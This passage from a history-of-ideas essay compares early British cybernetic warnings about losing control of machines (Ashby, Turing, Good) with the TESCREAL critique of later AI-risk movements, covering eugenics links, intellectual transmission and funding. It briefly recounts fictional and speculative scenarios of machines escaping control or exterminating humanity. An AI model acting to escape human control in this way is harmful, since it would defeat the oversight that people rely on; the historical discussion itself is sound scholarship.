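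Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the idea of TESCREAL a conspiracy theory and argued that each of the ideologies also has a progressive wing. Torres replied that the two had written before the theory was properly set out and had relied on a few social media posts. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to them, tracing their language about utopia and apocalypse to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that ancestry is real, it does not make the criticism false. Nor does the ancestry that Gebru and Torres trace make concerns about AI risk false, because whether a machine can be controlled does not depend on what the people who first worried about it believed.

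*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes a more useful distinction, borrowed from political philosophy, between the concept of AI safety, a general aim that many people can accept, and particular conceptions of it, such as one that treats AGI as humanity's destiny. On that account, the critics' objections apply to one conception. Ashby, Turing and Good show that people can hold the concept without that conception, because they wrote before anyone had combined the ideas that make it up.

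### Who was first

The British texts clearly came first, since Ashby published his warning in 1948, about forty years before the Extropians organised. This fits Torres's dates for the movement but conflicts with one part of the 2023 Truthdig article. There, Torres describes people who hoped that AGI would create a utopia and then, as it seemed to get closer, began to worry that it might destroy humanity.

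Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute roughly followed that order. According to Burden and colleagues, he founded it in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and it later turned to studying the dangers. The idea itself did not develop that way, since Ashby imagined losing control in the same article that announced his machine.

Fiction writers imagined machines escaping human control before the British cyberneticists did. In Karel Čapek's 1921 Czech play, robots exterminate humanity. In Jack Williamson's 1947 American story *With Folded Hands*, machines ordered to protect people from harm end up controlling every part of people's lives. Ashby's contribution was to connect such a story to a machine he had built and could demonstrate.

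### How the ideas travelled

Good's paper reached the later movement, but the movement may not have needed it. Vinge also knew of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge had published his first story about amplified intelligence in 1966, a year after Good's paper. Muehlhauser went through the early literature and said he had found no good idea in it that he had not already met elsewhere. The old ideas might have reached him through other people, or later writers might have worked them out for themselves.

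Muehlhauser's account of the 1990s supports Gebru and Torres. He writes that members of the Extropians' mailing list proposed many important ideas, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public. His account is credible because he had worked with Yudkowsky and had no reason to help the movement's critics. The Extropians were a community that discussed Good's argument for years, so any explanation of why the idea spread after 1990 has to include them.

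These early ideas began mainly in Britain but developed partly through exchange with Americans. According to Husbands and Holland, Claude Shannon and Walter Pitts, a mathematician who worked with McCulloch, attended meetings of the Ratio Club. Wiener planned to attend at least once, but travel difficulties and poor health prevented him. In their later article on McCulloch, Husbands and Holland find that he influenced several of the British and that some of them influenced him. Ashby attended the 1952 Macy conference at McCulloch's invitation. American publishers brought out Ashby's paper on an intelligence amplifier and Good's 1965 paper, and both men eventually moved to American universities.

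### Ideology and eugenics

A British setting does not rule out a connection with eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word in England in 1883, and Gebru and Torres call the tradition Anglo-American. *Cosmos-politanism* (Taillandier, 2024) begins the history of transhumanist visions with the First World War. In the 1920s, J. B. S. Haldane, an early British visionary, imagined a future in which children grow outside the womb and society selects their parents. He later joined the argument about Ashby's chess machine, but that argument was about where information comes from, not eugenics.

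The important question is whether the warnings depended on such views. Torres has proposed counting people as members of the movement if they want to create a new posthuman species. Ashby, Turing and Good do not meet that test in the texts they wrote between 1946 and 1965. Ashby presented his planning machine as a danger, Turing predicted a loss of control without recommending it, and Good wanted machines that would serve people.

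Some of their assumptions do resemble those that Gebru and Torres criticise. Ashby treated intelligence as a quantity that IQ tests measure and thought civilisation had too little of it. Many eugenicists agreed, but Ashby wanted to build machines rather than breed cleverer people. Good offered a choice between Utopia and extermination, and multiplied tiny probabilities by enormous values.

In a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Good considered a world in which machines without consciousness had replaced humanity. He gave it a value of zero and judged this better than many human societies, whose misery he thought made their value negative. Bostrom and other longtermists also add up happiness and suffering across whole populations, so Good is the closest of the three to longtermism. But his argument for an intelligence explosion does not use this calculation, so rejecting his ethics does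 not refute it.

Eliot Slater's career is more directly connected to the history of eugenics. In the 1930s he studied the genetics of schizophrenia in Munich with Ernst Rüdin, the psychiatrist who helped write the official commentary on Germany's 1933 compulsory sterilisation law. Husbands and Holland say that this research still underpins psychiatric genetics in Britain and America. Slater also wrote about the policy in a 1936 Eugenics Review article called "German Eugenics in Practice".

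Neither the research nor the article's title shows that he approved of compulsory sterilisation. In 1935 he married Lydia Pasternak, a biochemist from a Jewish family who had worked in Munich, which is hard to reconcile with sympathy for Nazi racial doctrine. His known contributions to the discussion of machines concern logical puzzles and chess statistics, not heredity, and he wrote none of the warnings. His work in Munich is not evidence of the other twenty members' opinions.

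### Who paid

Much of the money for the British work came from the state, including the military, and Good also worked for an American defence institute. Ashby served in the Royal Army Medical Corps from 1945 to 1947, according to the University of Illinois Archives, so he was in the army when he first wrote down the idea for the homeostat. Anyone who distrusts the later movement because rich and powerful people funded it has reason to be suspicious of this money too.

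But none of the British employers is known to have paid for the warnings, whereas the later movement had patrons who cared about its subject. According to Torres, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped DeepMind get early funding from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in DeepMind, helped found research centres on threats to humanity at Cambridge and in the United States. Thiel and Elon Musk helped start OpenAI.

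The British evidence cannot refute this account, which concerns money spent decades later, but it shows that the worry could arise without such patrons. An organised field of research probably needed them. Thirty years passed between Good's call for an association in 1970 and the founding of Yudkowsky's institute.
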